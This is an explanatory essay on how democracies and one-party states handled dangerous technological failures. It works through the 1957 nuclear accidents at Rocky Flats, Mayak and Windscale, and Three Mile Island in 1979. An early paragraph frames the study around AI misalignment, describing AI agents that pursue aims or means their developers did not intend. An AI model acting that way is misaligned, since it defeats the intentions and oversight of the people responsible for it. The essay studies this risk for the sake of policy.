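# How democracies and one-party states handle dangerous technological failures

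## What it means for a state to handle a technological failure well

Nuclear reactors, pathogen laboratories and airliners fail in every kind of state, but governments have differed widely in how fast they noticed such failures, whether they admitted them and what they did afterwards. Part of that difference may come from regime type, meaning how a state chooses and can remove its rulers. The usual contrast is between democracies, where voters can remove a government in contested elections, and one-party states, such as the former Soviet Union and China today, where a single party holds power and no rival may lawfully compete for it.

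The contrast between democracies and one-party states now has a practical use because the United States and China lead the development of artificial intelligence (AI). AI misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. It is a particular concern with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. An early sign of misalignment is a case of such behaviour observed before it causes irreversible harm. Governments have little experience of responding to these signs, but they have decades of experience with dangerous failures in other technologies.

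### Detection, disclosure and correction

Handling a failure involves three separate acts. Detection means that someone able to act recognises that a dangerous failure has happened or is likely. Disclosure means telling those at risk, the public or other states about it. Correction means removing the cause, in the same system and in others like it. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from ESReDA, a European association for safety and reliability research, divides the work more finely into reporting, analysis, planning corrective action, carrying it out and monitoring whether it worked. It warns that an organisation learns nothing useful unless it completes every step.

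A state can do well at one of these acts and badly at another, as the United States did with the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the booster joints on earlier flights, and on the night before the January 1986 launch they advised against flying in the cold. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. The fault had been detected but not corrected. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) cites Challenger as a disaster in which an organisation failed to deal with precursors, which are earlier and smaller events that show the same fault, as the damaged seals did. Yet a presidential commission took evidence in public and within five months published the physical cause and a harsh account of how NASA, the American space agency, had made its decision.

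The same case shows why the starting point matters when measuring the disclosure lag, the time between detection inside an organisation and disclosure to the public. The lag was a matter of weeks counted from the explosion, but more than four years counted from the first damaged seal, in 1981.

### The argument for elections and a free press

The best-known argument that regime type matters comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. India had famines under British rule, the last in 1943, but none once it had multiparty elections and independent newspapers. China was in many ways doing much better than India economically, yet nearly 30 million people died in its famine of 1958–61, and the government left the policies behind it in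 place for three years.

Sen's explanation starts from the fact that famines are easy to prevent. The people who starve are the poorest, so a government can save them by restoring their incomes, for example through public employment, so that they can buy food. Governments differ in whether they try. One that faces elections, opposition parties and a critical press will suffer politically if it does nothing. In China nobody could publicly challenge the policies causing the famine, which went on killing millions of people a year.

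Sen extended the argument to economic and social disasters in general, but it is less clear how well it applies to technology. Famine spreads over months and anyone can see it, whereas a radiation leak or a fault in flight software may be invisible to everyone outside the plant or the company. Reporters then have nothing to write until an insider talks or people fall ill, and the remedy may require knowledge that only the operator has. In such cases a free press probably helps most by giving insiders somewhere to take what they know. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, also challenged Sen's account of famine itself, citing the Bihar famine of 1966–67 in independent, democratic India and pointing out that his case rests partly on prior assumptions about human motivation. The dispute depends largely on the word "substantial", since a famine too small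 to meet that description would not contradict Sen's rule.

Rulers who censor also make it harder for themselves to learn about failures. They hear about events in factories, laboratories and provinces from subordinates whose careers depend on good results, so those subordinates have reason to report failures late, understate them or hide them. Officials at every level have the same incentive. In a democracy, a newspaper, an opposition politician or a court may expose an official who misreports, but a ruler who has silenced all of these has lost that check on his own staff.

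Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin (2009) argued in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* that freer media present a dictator with a trade-off. He can see which officials perform badly, which gives them a reason to do better, but citizens also learn how bad things are, which may help to bring him down. A dictator with large oil revenues can tolerate poor administration, so he censors heavily. One without oil needs competent officials and allows more reporting. On this account, the information problem varies widely among autocracies, and a ruler can ease it by allowing criticism of local officials while forbidding criticism of himself.

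Leaders who learn of a failure do not necessarily disclose it to the public, however. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) models dictators who keep power by convincing people that they are competent. Citizens cannot observe competence directly, so they infer it from their living standards, from propaganda and from what well-informed members of the elite say in independent media. If they conclude that the dictator is incompetent, they overthrow him. An explosion at a state-run plant would be evidence of incompetence, so the dictator would have a motive to hide it even after he had learned the truth and ordered repairs.

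In *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy*, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland reach a similar result by looking at how economic statistics affect protest. They start from the premise that people join a protest only if they expect others to join. For that, each person must believe that others also know things are going badly, and credible published figures create this shared belief. Publication therefore helps voters in a democracy tell good leaders from bad, while in an autocracy it raises the risk of mass unrest. Autocrats usually have an incentive to withhold the figures, but a bold one may publish them because the threat of an uprising frightens the ruling elite into loyalty and so makes coups less likely. A government's announcement that one of its reactors has released radiation would create shared knowledge in the same way as a bad growth figure, and probably faster.

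### The argument for central command

A state that knows about a danger still has to remove it. A party leadership that controls the courts, the legislature and the enterprise at fault can order a halt and expect obedience the same day. It can shut every reactor of one design, ground a fleet or seal off a city without winning a lawsuit or a vote. It can send soldiers, engineers and money to the site from anywhere in the country, and it can make a state company absorb losses that would bankrupt a private one.

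Elected governments face obstacles at each of these points. A manufacturer can contest an order in court and keep selling while the case is pending. It can lobby legislators, who need campaign money and jobs in their districts. Its regulator may depend on it for technical knowledge and recruit from its staff, and may end up serving the industry it is meant to oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. Short electoral terms also discourage prevention, which costs money now, while its benefit, an accident that does not happen, comes later and earns no gratitude. A contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *What's the Point of Democracy* described the worry that citizens may use their rights to block measures a country needs because those measures hurt in the short term. The contributor granted that outcomes can be worse as a result but defended the rights regardless.

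Oversight of American industry has sometimes been weak. In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. After the accident the inspectors returned, found "an accident waiting [to] happen" and fined the owner, Union Carbide. Perrow adds that private firms own many of the riskiest systems in the United States, that competition pushes these firms to run them hotter, faster and bigger, and that regulation has not kept up as such systems multiply.

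One-party states can halt a dangerous technology quickly, but democracies have emergency powers too, and use them. In a one-party state, the government often owns the plant, sets its production targets and appoints its inspectors, so the regulator isn't independent. Officials there work to plan deadlines, which can encourage short-term thinking as much as elections do. The power to stop something everywhere at once can also be used to start something harmful, as when China's leaders imposed the policies that brought on the famine. Speed is still an advantage, but only when the person who can order a halt has heard the truth and wants to act on it.

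### Organisations and technologies

Some sociologists would trace accidents to causes well below the level of the regime. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow (1999) named two properties of a technology that make a major accident almost inevitable in the long run. One is complexity, which means that no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. The other is tight coupling, which means that a process, once started, leaves no time or slack to intervene. Small failures, each harmless alone, can then combine in ways that no designer anticipated, defeat the safeguards and spread. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand the failure of one part but cannot keep it from bringing down others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can always replace an absent teacher. Nuclear plants have both properties, as do aircraft,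 chemical plants and nuclear weapons in Perrow's scheme.

Perrow also describes a dilemma that bears on the argument for central command. Tight coupling calls for centralised decisions, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But complexity calls for decentralised decisions, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of an unexpected interaction. An organisation can hardly do both at once. Perrow wrote this about companies and plants, but if it also holds for states, a centralised state is at a disadvantage until a failure is understood and has an advantage afterwards.

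In *The limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's pessimism with the more hopeful view of researchers on "high reliability organisations", who had argued that good design and management can make up for human frailty. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features they recommend, including leaders who put safety first, redundant channels of communication, authority for the people closest to a problem, and learning from near misses. Sagan tested both views on the American nuclear arsenal, whose operators had every reason to be careful, and found a history of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, some incidents led pilots and radar operators to believe that the country was under nuclear attack. *Limits of safety* (1995), a conference abstract of his work, gives three reasons. Backup devices often introduced hidden faults that several systems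 shared, failures spread quickly from one system to the next, and the narrow interests of people in the organisations limited what anyone learned. Perrow reads these results as a defeat for the high reliability school. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also doubt that the school's conclusions carry over to complex, high-risk systems.

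Perrow does not attribute every accident to technology and organisation, so his account leaves room for two states with the same reactor and production targets to have different accident records. He counts the Challenger loss, the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, and the Chernobyl explosion as avoidable, the result of large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. He attributes such accidents to pressure to produce, to investigators with an interest in blaming the lowest-ranking operators, and to arrangements that let an enterprise leave the public to bear the harm from its risks. Politics can alter all three. The regime may therefore matter less for whether a complex system fails than for how many additional, avoidable failures occur and what happens in the days and years afterwards.

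### Three traps in comparing states

Failures that a government hid successfully are missing from the record. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, defines a "near miss" in nuclear power as a fault that raises the risk of core damage enough for the American regulator to send an inspection team. Where no regulator sends a team, the same fault goes unrecorded. Concealment makes a secretive state look safer than it is, because its failures go uncounted. It can also make that state look worse at correction, because the failures that come to light tend to be those too large to hide, while faults that engineers fixed quickly and quietly stay unknown. Demographers can partly fill the gaps by estimating excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what earlier years would predict, even where a government publishes no cause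 of death. Hollyer and colleagues go further and treat the gaps themselves as evidence, on the principle that "missing data are data".

Democracies and one-party states also differ in wealth and state capacity. Detecting a leak takes instruments, laboratories and trained inspectors, and a poor state may be slow because it lacks them. Hollyer and colleagues separate the capacity to collect information from the willingness to release it, a distinction that also applies to accidents. The United States and Britain were democracies and also two of the richest and best-equipped states of the twentieth century, so comparing them with the Soviet Union or China mixes the effect of regime with the effects of wealth and capacity. Sen objects similarly to citing Singapore as evidence that authoritarian rule brings growth, since Botswana, a democracy with one of the best growth records in the world, could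 be cited for the opposite conclusion. A few cases can show how a mechanism works, but estimating its average strength takes studies of many countries that account for income.

Because every state keeps military work secret, it is fairer to compare military programmes with military programmes and civilian ones with civilian ones. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory within days of a serious accident at Three Mile Island, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania. Comparing these two accidents would credit democracy with some of the openness that belongs to civilian industry. Sagan found the close calls he describes in formerly classified archives, and he reports that cover-ups limited what Americans learned from them, although the United States had a free press and regular elections throughout.

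### The questions put to each case

The number of dead is a poor measure of how well a state handled a failure, because much of it is luck. Perrow reports an American government calculation that in 20 years the country had 17 chemical releases with the catastrophic potential of Bhopal, where between 4,000 and 10,000 people died. The wind, the hour or the distance to the nearest houses spared the Americans. Conduct is a better basis for comparison, and four questions bring it out:

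1. What did people know beforehand? The psychologist James Reason found that in several major accidents many of the root causes had been present in the system long before anything visibly went wrong. Hindsight makes every warning look plain, as it did for the inspectors in West Virginia, so the warnings that count are those that reached someone able to act before the accident.
2. How long did disclosure take? The people living nearby, the wider public and foreign governments often learned at different times, and each delay needs its own date.
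3. Who forced it? An operator may come forward unprompted, or a reporter, a court, a doctor or a foreign monitoring station may leave the government no choice. The answer bears directly on Sen's argument, which depends on the press and the opposition doing this work.
4. What did the state fix, and when? Dismissing or jailing the operators does not count as correction if the next crew inherits the same machine. Nor does repairing one plant if others of the same design keep running unchanged. Perrow notes that investigators rarely look at plants that had the same conditions and no accident, and those are the places where a correction can still prevent one.

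## Three nuclear weapons accidents in the autumn of 1957

Within thirty days in the autumn of 1957, plants making material for nuclear weapons had serious accidents in the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. All three governments treated the work as a military secret, which makes the comparison fairer than most. It is still loose, because the accidents differed enormously in size and released different substances, some much easier to keep secret than others.

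### What failed

The Rocky Flats plant, about 15 miles northwest of Denver, Colorado, shaped plutonium into the cores of nuclear bombs. The Dow Chemical Company ran it for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then controlled weapons production. Small pieces of plutonium can catch fire on their own, and on 11 September some ignited inside a sealed cabinet where staff handled the metal. The fire broke through the filters that cleaned the building's exhaust air. Plutonium is most dangerous when people inhale it, but small amounts cause no early symptoms, and nobody was then measuring plutonium in the air around Denver. *Plutonium releases from the 1957 fire at Rocky Flats* later reconstructed the release from environmental data collected around that time and a model of how the wind spread the smoke.

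Eighteen days later a tank of liquid waste exploded at Mayak, a secret complex in the southern Urals that had produced the first Soviet bomb. Extracting plutonium leaves a liquid so radioactive that it heats itself. Mayak stored it in underground steel tanks cooled by heat exchangers, according to Johnston's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957*. Thomas Rabl writes in an essay for the Environment & Society Portal that the cooling of one tank failed and nobody noticed. The waste heated to about 350 degrees Celsius and exploded, bursting a 160-ton concrete cover. Akleyev, Krestinina and colleagues (2017) put the release at 20 million curies (a unit of radioactivity), of which 2 million spread beyond the site. The accident is usually called the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town.

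On 10 October a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. It was one of two that made plutonium for British bombs. Their graphite cores stored energy as neutrons struck them, and operators had to heat the cores from time to time to release it. Engineers still understood this procedure poorly, according to La Radioactivité's *Windscale accident*. This time the heating ran out of control. On the afternoon of the 10th, staff looked into the core and saw uranium cartridges glowing red. The fire burned for 16 hours. Filters on the chimney, nicknamed "Cockcroft's folly" after the physicist who had insisted on them, caught part of the radioactivity, but enough iodine-131 escaped to contaminate the pasture. Cows pass iodine into their milk, and it concentrates in the thyroid glands of children who drink it.

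### What the neighbours heard

Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, issued its first public statement at 13:00 on 11 October, twenty and a half hours after staff saw the red-hot fuel, according to times in Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament. Restrictions on local milk began on 12 October. They covered 17 farms at first, as Nuclear Engineering International reports, and about 200 square miles and 1,100 farms at their widest. The government lifted them in stages between 31 October and late November, according to Hansard (1961).

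On 31 October the agriculture minister also told Parliament why farmers had poured away milk, saying that the iodine might have put young children who lived wholly on milk at some risk (Hansard 1957). He added that the farmers had received full payment for the milk.

Even this openness had limits. In an exchange printed in Hansard (1957), Frank Anderson, a Member of Parliament (MP), asked why the warning had taken almost 24 hours and when the schools had heard. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, replied that nobody had informed the public or the schools directly because radioactivity "in the air or on the ground" had never approached a dangerous level. His answer did not mention milk, which was the source of the danger.

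Officials around Mayak gave orders without explaining them. They made peasants slaughter their livestock, bury their crops and plough their farmland, and they emptied and demolished more than 20 villages with over 11,000 inhabitants. The regional press noticed strange colours in the sky and speculated about polar lights. Officials moved people out of the worst-hit villages within ten days, but other settlements, 35 to 55 kilometres from the explosion, waited up to 250 days, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*. During that time, people there received no official explanation of why the contaminated land was dangerous. The people moved within ten days had already received external doses of 650 to 1,300 milligrays, and a dose of about 1,000 milligrays received at once can cause radiation sickness.

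Soviet and British officials both destroyed contaminated food and brought in clean supplies, but only the British farmers and parents learned why, and so could take precautions of their own. The Soviet state acted on a far larger scale, and Akleyev and colleagues consider its protective measures to have worked to a considerable degree. An order to leave at once protects people even if they do not understand it, so the reasons mattered more to those whom officials left in place for months.

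In Colorado, the AEC did not evacuate anyone or tell people living downwind that plutonium had escaped from the building. The Soviet authorities did not tell people downwind of their accident about the release either.

### How outsiders found the plutonium at Rocky Flats

A second large fire broke out at Rocky Flats on 11 May 1969. Len Ackland, a journalism professor who wrote a book about the plant, told High Country News that the fire almost went through the roof, which he thought would have caused a disaster like Chernobyl. After the fire, a group of local scientists, the Colorado Committee on Environmental Information, checked the surrounding soil for plutonium. In 1970 one of them, Edward Martell, reported finding plutonium outside the plant's boundary.

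The AEC sent two of its own scientists, P. W. Krey and E. P. Hardy, to test the claim. They "more than confirmed" the accuracy of the work and mapped the contamination, according to a history published by Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship, a group critical of the plant.

The committee had been looking for traces of the 1969 fire, but most of the plutonium came from other events. *Evaluation of Historical Environmental Data*, a study for the state of Colorado, identifies leaking drums of waste oil as the source of the largest contamination near the site. Wind carried soil from beneath the drums off the plant's land, especially in 1968 and 1969. The study counts the 1957 fire among the other important sources.

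The 1957 release therefore became known largely because a later accident had prompted people to take samples. A full accounting took another two decades or more. In the 1990s the state commissioned studies of past exposure, overseen by a panel that included community members. RAC's *Rocky Flats Historical Public Exposures Project* produced 20 technical reports and found that neighbours had breathed plutonium from routine operations, the 1957 fire and windblown soil. By then many of the people exposed in 1957 would have moved away or died.

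### What the CIA knew about Kyshtym

Vague reports of a Soviet nuclear accident appeared in the Western press from 1958, but the first account by a named and knowledgeable person came in 1976. That year Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist living in exile in England, wrote in *New Scientist* that buried reactor waste had overheated and erupted in the Urals, killing hundreds of people.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been collecting reports on the accident for 18 years. Its files are in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, a set of papers from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator. The earliest report that the CIA later released dates from May 1958. One from March 1959 describes an accident at the "Kasli" atomic plant, after which food shops in a nearby town closed for fear of radiation. When new supplies arrived two days later, the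 queues resembled those of the Second World War, and a few leading citizens angered everyone else by wearing small radiation counters. Another informant said that the authorities had burned down villages and let the inhabitants take only the clothes they wore.

In 1977 Critical Mass, an American citizens' group opposed to unsafe nuclear power, requested the files under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to ask for federal records. On 11 November the CIA sent 14 items, of which three were news clippings and the other eleven had passages removed. It withheld 15 more entirely. Medvedev's explanation concerns what happened in the Urals, while Rabl's essay addresses why Washington kept quiet. Rabl writes that the CIA had a clear picture by 1960 and kept it from the public to protect the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium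 works in Washington state.

The documents support only part of this. The CIA knew that a nuclear accident had contaminated a region and emptied villages, but its informants disagreed about the date and the cause, and some had heard of an atomic explosion. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an internal CIA memorandum, shows that the agency's analysts were still wrong about the cause 20 years later. They called an explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event" and dismissed many of the agency's own reports as hearsay. The memorandum partly supports Rabl on motive. It advised against publishing an unclassified account, partly because Americans were arguing over reactor safety and waste storage and the agency might "get caught in the middle".

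Other American officials doubted Medvedev. In January 1978 Dale Myers, under secretary at the Department of Energy, told a congressional committee chairman that the CIA reports gave no basis for blaming radioactive waste. Soran and Stillman, two scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, accepted in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* that a contaminated area existed but completely rejected a waste accident as its cause. Medvedev was right that a waste accident was the cause. When an American delegation visiting the Soviet Union in 1978 asked about the accident, its hosts replied that they knew nothing of it and dealt only with peaceful power stations.

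The Soviet government admitted the accident on 16 June 1989, three years after Chernobyl had shown that its secrecy extended to civilian reactors. *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that a deputy minister, Boris Nikipelov, gave figures of 2 million curies of radioactivity and more than 10,000 people evacuated. The official news agency said that there had been no casualties and that the government had kept silent for so long because the plant was military. Soviet specialists then wrote a report for the International Atomic Energy Agency. An American study for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency also reports that nobody died immediately, so Medvedev's estimate of hundreds of deaths was probably too high, at least for the first days.

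### What Macmillan withheld

An inquiry into the Windscale accident began within a week. Sir William Penney, a physicist who had led the British bomb project, chaired a committee that interviewed 37 people and reported to the Authority on 26 October, according to the introduction to the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. On 8 November Macmillan gave Parliament a white paper with "a less technical version" of the committee's report. The white paper blamed human error, poor management and faulty instruments, according to the BBC's *Inquiry publishes cause of nuclear fire*. Macmillan also told MPs that there was no evidence of significant harm to anyone (Hansard, 1957).

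The full report became public only in January 1988, when the government released its 1957 papers under a 30-year rule. The papers showed that Macmillan had ordered the rewriting himself and that officials had tried to recover every copy of the original. In the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy*, the Authority's secretary said the government had mainly feared the effect on the Americans, whose nuclear cooperation Britain wanted. That is hard to reconcile with other papers in the same release, which show that members of an American atomic energy team received information from the original inquiry. A broadcast listed by Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988) gave a different motive, fear for public confidence in the nuclear industry. Macmillan may have had both motives.

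A minister claimed in Hansard (1988) that the papers contained nothing about the fire's causes or effects that was not already public. The claim has some merit. According to Hansard (1988), the Authority's staff had presented their survey of the district to a United Nations conference in 1958, and two technical papers that year mentioned the release of polonium-210, which is dangerous to the lungs. Few parents in Cumberland would have read any of this, but any physicist could have found it. The information kept secret for 30 years was mostly the original wording and the prime minister's role in changing it.

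### Three disclosure lags

The lag depends on which fact one is waiting for. The table counts from the day of each accident.

| | Rocky Flats | Mayak | Windscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 11 September 1957 | 29 September 1957 | 10 October 1957 |
| Outsider's public account of the release | 1970, after 12 to 13 years | 1976, after 19 years | None needed |
| Official admission of contamination off the site | 1970, after 12 to 13 years | June 1989, after 31 years and 8 months | 12 October 1957, after about 2 days |
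| Fuller official account | 1990s, after more than 30 years | 1989, after about 32 years | January 1988, after 30 years and 3 months |

The three states look much alike in the bottom row. Britain took about as long to publish the Penney report as the Soviet Union took to admit that there had been an accident at all. But the British public was less harmed by the delay because its government concealed only part of what had happened. British families knew which milk to avoid, and foreign scientists had measurements to work from. The Soviet Union concealed the whole accident, so the public had no such warnings, scientists abroad had no measurements, and rumours spread of atomic explosions and mass deaths.

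It also slowed learning abroad. In his 1978 letter, Myers wrote that his department had been unable to think of a credible accident in which radioactive waste exploded, and that he had assumed Soviet storage was much like America's. A Soviet waste tank had exploded in 1957, and American managers of similar tanks would have had good reason to study the accident.

Rocky Flats fits poorly with the expectation that democracy produces openness. Its disclosure lag of 12 to 13 years falls between those of the other two accidents, and the AEC disclosed nothing until outsiders forced it to. The nature of the release probably explains part of the contrast with Windscale. Iodine in milk threatened children within days, and the response required the help of a thousand farmers. Plutonium in the soil required no immediate public action, so the AEC could easily stay silent.

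### What the outsiders could do

Military secrecy led the American and British governments to conceal things too, so in this respect regime type mattered less than one might hope. But in both democracies, people outside the weapons programme could investigate it without permission. Martell's group could take soil samples and publish the results, the AEC had to answer them in public, and Colorado and the federal government later began to regulate the plant. Critical Mass could make the CIA hand over files. Landowners near Rocky Flats could sue the companies that had run it, and one case was settled for $375 million in 2016. Soviet citizens could do none of this, and Medvedev published from England.

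Those freedoms worked slowly and had almost no effect in 1957. Independent programmes to measure plutonium in American air began only in 1965, so a reporter in Denver had no independent measurements to use when officials said nothing. In Britain the leader of the opposition, Hugh Gaitskell, joined in praising the Authority. When another MP asked for an independent committee, Macmillan answered that nearly all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another. A free press and an opposition were of limited use while the state employed nearly everyone who understood the subject. No one forced the release of the Penney report, which became public when its time limit expired.

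The three sites also had mixed records of correcting their failures. Britain never restarted either Windscale reactor, and a further review by the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck appeared in July 1958. Rocky Flats had another large plutonium fire 12 years later. Mayak had dumped waste into the Techa river from 1949 to 1956, and in 1967 wind spread radioactive dust from the bed of a lake where it also dumped waste, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. Windscale, the only site to disclose its accident within days, was also the only one that did not have another like it. Three cases prove little, especially since the fire had wrecked the Windscale reactor and left Britain less to lose by closing it.

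## Three Mile Island, 1979

Three Mile Island was an ordinary power station, unlike the secret military plants where the accidents of 1957 happened. It stood on an island in the Susquehanna River, ten miles from Harrisburg, the capital of Pennsylvania. A private utility, Metropolitan Edison, ran its two reactors, and reporters could telephone the company. On 28 March 1979 the newer reactor, Unit 2, lost its cooling and part of its core melted. The accident remains the most serious in American commercial nuclear power, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

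### How the core melted

A reactor of this type has two separate circuits of water. Water in the primary circuit, kept under enough pressure to stop it boiling, carries heat away from the core. In the steam generators, it heats the secondary circuit's feedwater, which turns to steam and drives the turbine.

At 4:00 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends. The primary water grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and the primary circuit began to lose water through it. A light on the control panel showed only whether the electrical signal holding the valve open was on. When the light went out, the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

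After about two minutes the emergency cooling pumps started automatically. They would have replaced the lost water if the operators had left them alone. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank at the top of the primary circuit that normally holds a cushion of steam. They had been trained never to let it fill completely, because without the cushion a surge in pressure could burst a pipe. The level was rising, so they concluded that the circuit held too much water. They stopped one emergency pump and cut the other to a small fraction of its flow. The level was actually rising because water was boiling elsewhere in the circuit and the steam was pushing the remaining water up towards the open valve.

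Over the next hour and a half the steam made the main circulating pumps vibrate, and the operators switched those off too. At 6:22 a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the relief valve and had the crew close a second valve in the same pipe. More than a third of the coolant had escaped by then. The upper part of the core was uncovered, the metal tubes around the fuel reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, and about half of the core eventually melted. The steel vessel and the concrete building around it held. Engineers first saw how badly the core had collapsed in 1982, when they lowered a camera into the vessel.

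Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter set up the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its 12 members included a trade union leader and a resident of the nearest town. In *The Need for Change* (1979), the commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but it did not consider their error the fundamental cause. Training had barely covered serious accidents, the written procedures were confusing, and more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes. The commission also found that lessons from an earlier accident had never reached the operators.

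### The warnings after Davis-Besse

That accident took place on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a new plant near Toledo, Ohio. Devanney explains in *A Little Background* that its reactor was nearly identical to the one at Three Mile Island and came from the same supplier, Babcock and Wilcox. Davis-Besse lost its feedwater, the relief valve opened and stuck, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut the emergency cooling. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes the accident in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. After about 20 minutes his crew realised that the valve was open and closed the one behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent power and its fuel was almost new, so there was little heat to remove and no damage.

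Two engineers at Babcock and Wilcox understood that luck had played a part. On 1 November 1977, Joseph Kelly wrote to colleagues proposing that the company tell customers more clearly when to leave the emergency pumps running. Someone in the department that dealt with customers replied that the Davis-Besse operators had acted correctly. On 9 February 1978, Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, raised the matter with its licensing manager. Dunn (1978) wrote in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* that the pumps must run at full flow until they could make up for the heat coming from the reactor, and warned that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core.

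The customer department hesitated because it feared the opposite danger, that operators who kept the pumps running might fill the pressurizer and damage the plant. In August 1978 it asked a third department to settle the question, which had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The company also did not report Dunn's concern to the NRC, although a federal rule in force since January 1978 required suppliers to report safety defects.

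Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, reached the same conclusion by studying the design. The Michigan Daily (1979) reported that he had written a 29-page study in January 1978, warning that the pressurizer level was not a reliable guide to whether the core had enough water and might lead an operator to switch off the emergency pumps. He sent the study to Babcock and Wilcox in April 1978 and received no answer until early 1979. Michelson was also a consultant to the NRC, where some of the staff had raised similar worries. One inspector, James Creswell, took his concerns about Davis-Besse to two of the agency's five commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

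The Kemeny Commission described the fault as a lack of "closure". People raised important safety questions and sometimes studied them, but nobody followed them through to a decision or told the operators. Secrecy had little to do with it, since Kelly and Dunn could write freely and nobody had forbidden Michelson to publish. A free press did not help because no reporter knew there was a question to ask. Soviet officials also failed to pass warnings on to operators before the Chernobyl explosion of 1986.

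The combination of failures at Three Mile Island had already occurred in Ohio, and at least two engineers had described in writing how it could end. It still came as a surprise, largely because of poor communication beforehand. Perrow treats Three Mile Island as the model of a normal accident, in which nobody could have foreseen how the failures would combine. He is right about the operators, who could not have worked it out in the few minutes they had, but not about the engineers.

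### The first five days

Plant managers declared a site emergency at 6:56 on the Wednesday morning, and the state's emergency agency received its first call at about 7:00. At 7:24 the managers declared a general emergency, the most serious category. The public learned of the accident from a Harrisburg radio station, WKBO, whose traffic reporter had picked up talk of police and firemen mobilising near the plant. Its news director rang the plant, and the switchboard put him through to the control room. WKBO broadcast the story at 8:25, about four and a half hours after the pumps stopped, which was much quicker than the first statement at Windscale.

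The public communication that followed was much less impressive. Metropolitan Edison told reporters that a feedwater pump had malfunctioned, that the unit would be out of service for about a week, and that it expected no significant radiation outside the plant. At 10:55 the lieutenant governor, William Scranton, relied on the company's account when he announced that everything was under control and the public was in no danger. Over the next few hours the company vented steam into the air without telling him. At 4:30 that afternoon he said that the company had given out conflicting information and that the situation was more complex than it had led the state to believe.

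On Thursday an NRC official told reporters that the danger was over for people living nearby. That evening a sample of the coolant showed that the core was severely damaged.

The worst confusion came on Friday, 30 March. Early that morning operators released some radioactive gas while moving it between tanks, and a helicopter measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above the chimney. A chest X-ray gives a dose of about six millirems. NRC staff near Washington believed the figure applied to people on the ground, so at about 9:15 one of them advised the state to evacuate everyone within ten miles downwind. A county official warned on the radio that an evacuation might be coming, but the state's own radiation experts thought one was unnecessary.

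The governor, Dick Thornburgh, had been in office for ten weeks. He called the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who withdrew the advice but could tell him little else. Hendrie had just told his fellow commissioners that he and Thornburgh were like "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". At about 10:25 Thornburgh asked people within ten miles to stay indoors. At 12:30 he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and closed 23 schools.

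Over the weekend, NRC officials disagreed about whether a hydrogen bubble at the top of the reactor vessel could explode. The hydrogen had come from the damaged fuel and could not explode without oxygen. Radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and a group at NRC headquarters led by Roger Mattson calculated that enough oxygen might build up within days. On Saturday evening the Associated Press reported that the bubble could become explosive. Harold Denton, the NRC official whom Carter had sent to the plant, told reporters that there was no immediate danger. His colleague Victor Stello argued that under high pressure, with so much hydrogen already in the water, any oxygen would quickly recombine with it. Mattson and Stello were still arguing on Sunday when Carter arrived to tour the control room.

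Stello was right, and the NRC accepted this by that afternoon. On Monday Denton announced that the bubble had shrunk dramatically, but he did not say clearly that it could never have exploded. The Kemeny Commission later criticised the NRC for making no effort to tell the public of its mistake.

An NRC survey estimated that 144,000 people, or 39 per cent of those living within 15 miles of the plant, left home. Thornburgh's advice had covered only about 3,500. Many of the others reasonably left because officials kept contradicting one another. The commission found no systematic cover-up and blamed most errors in the news on officials who were ignorant or confused.

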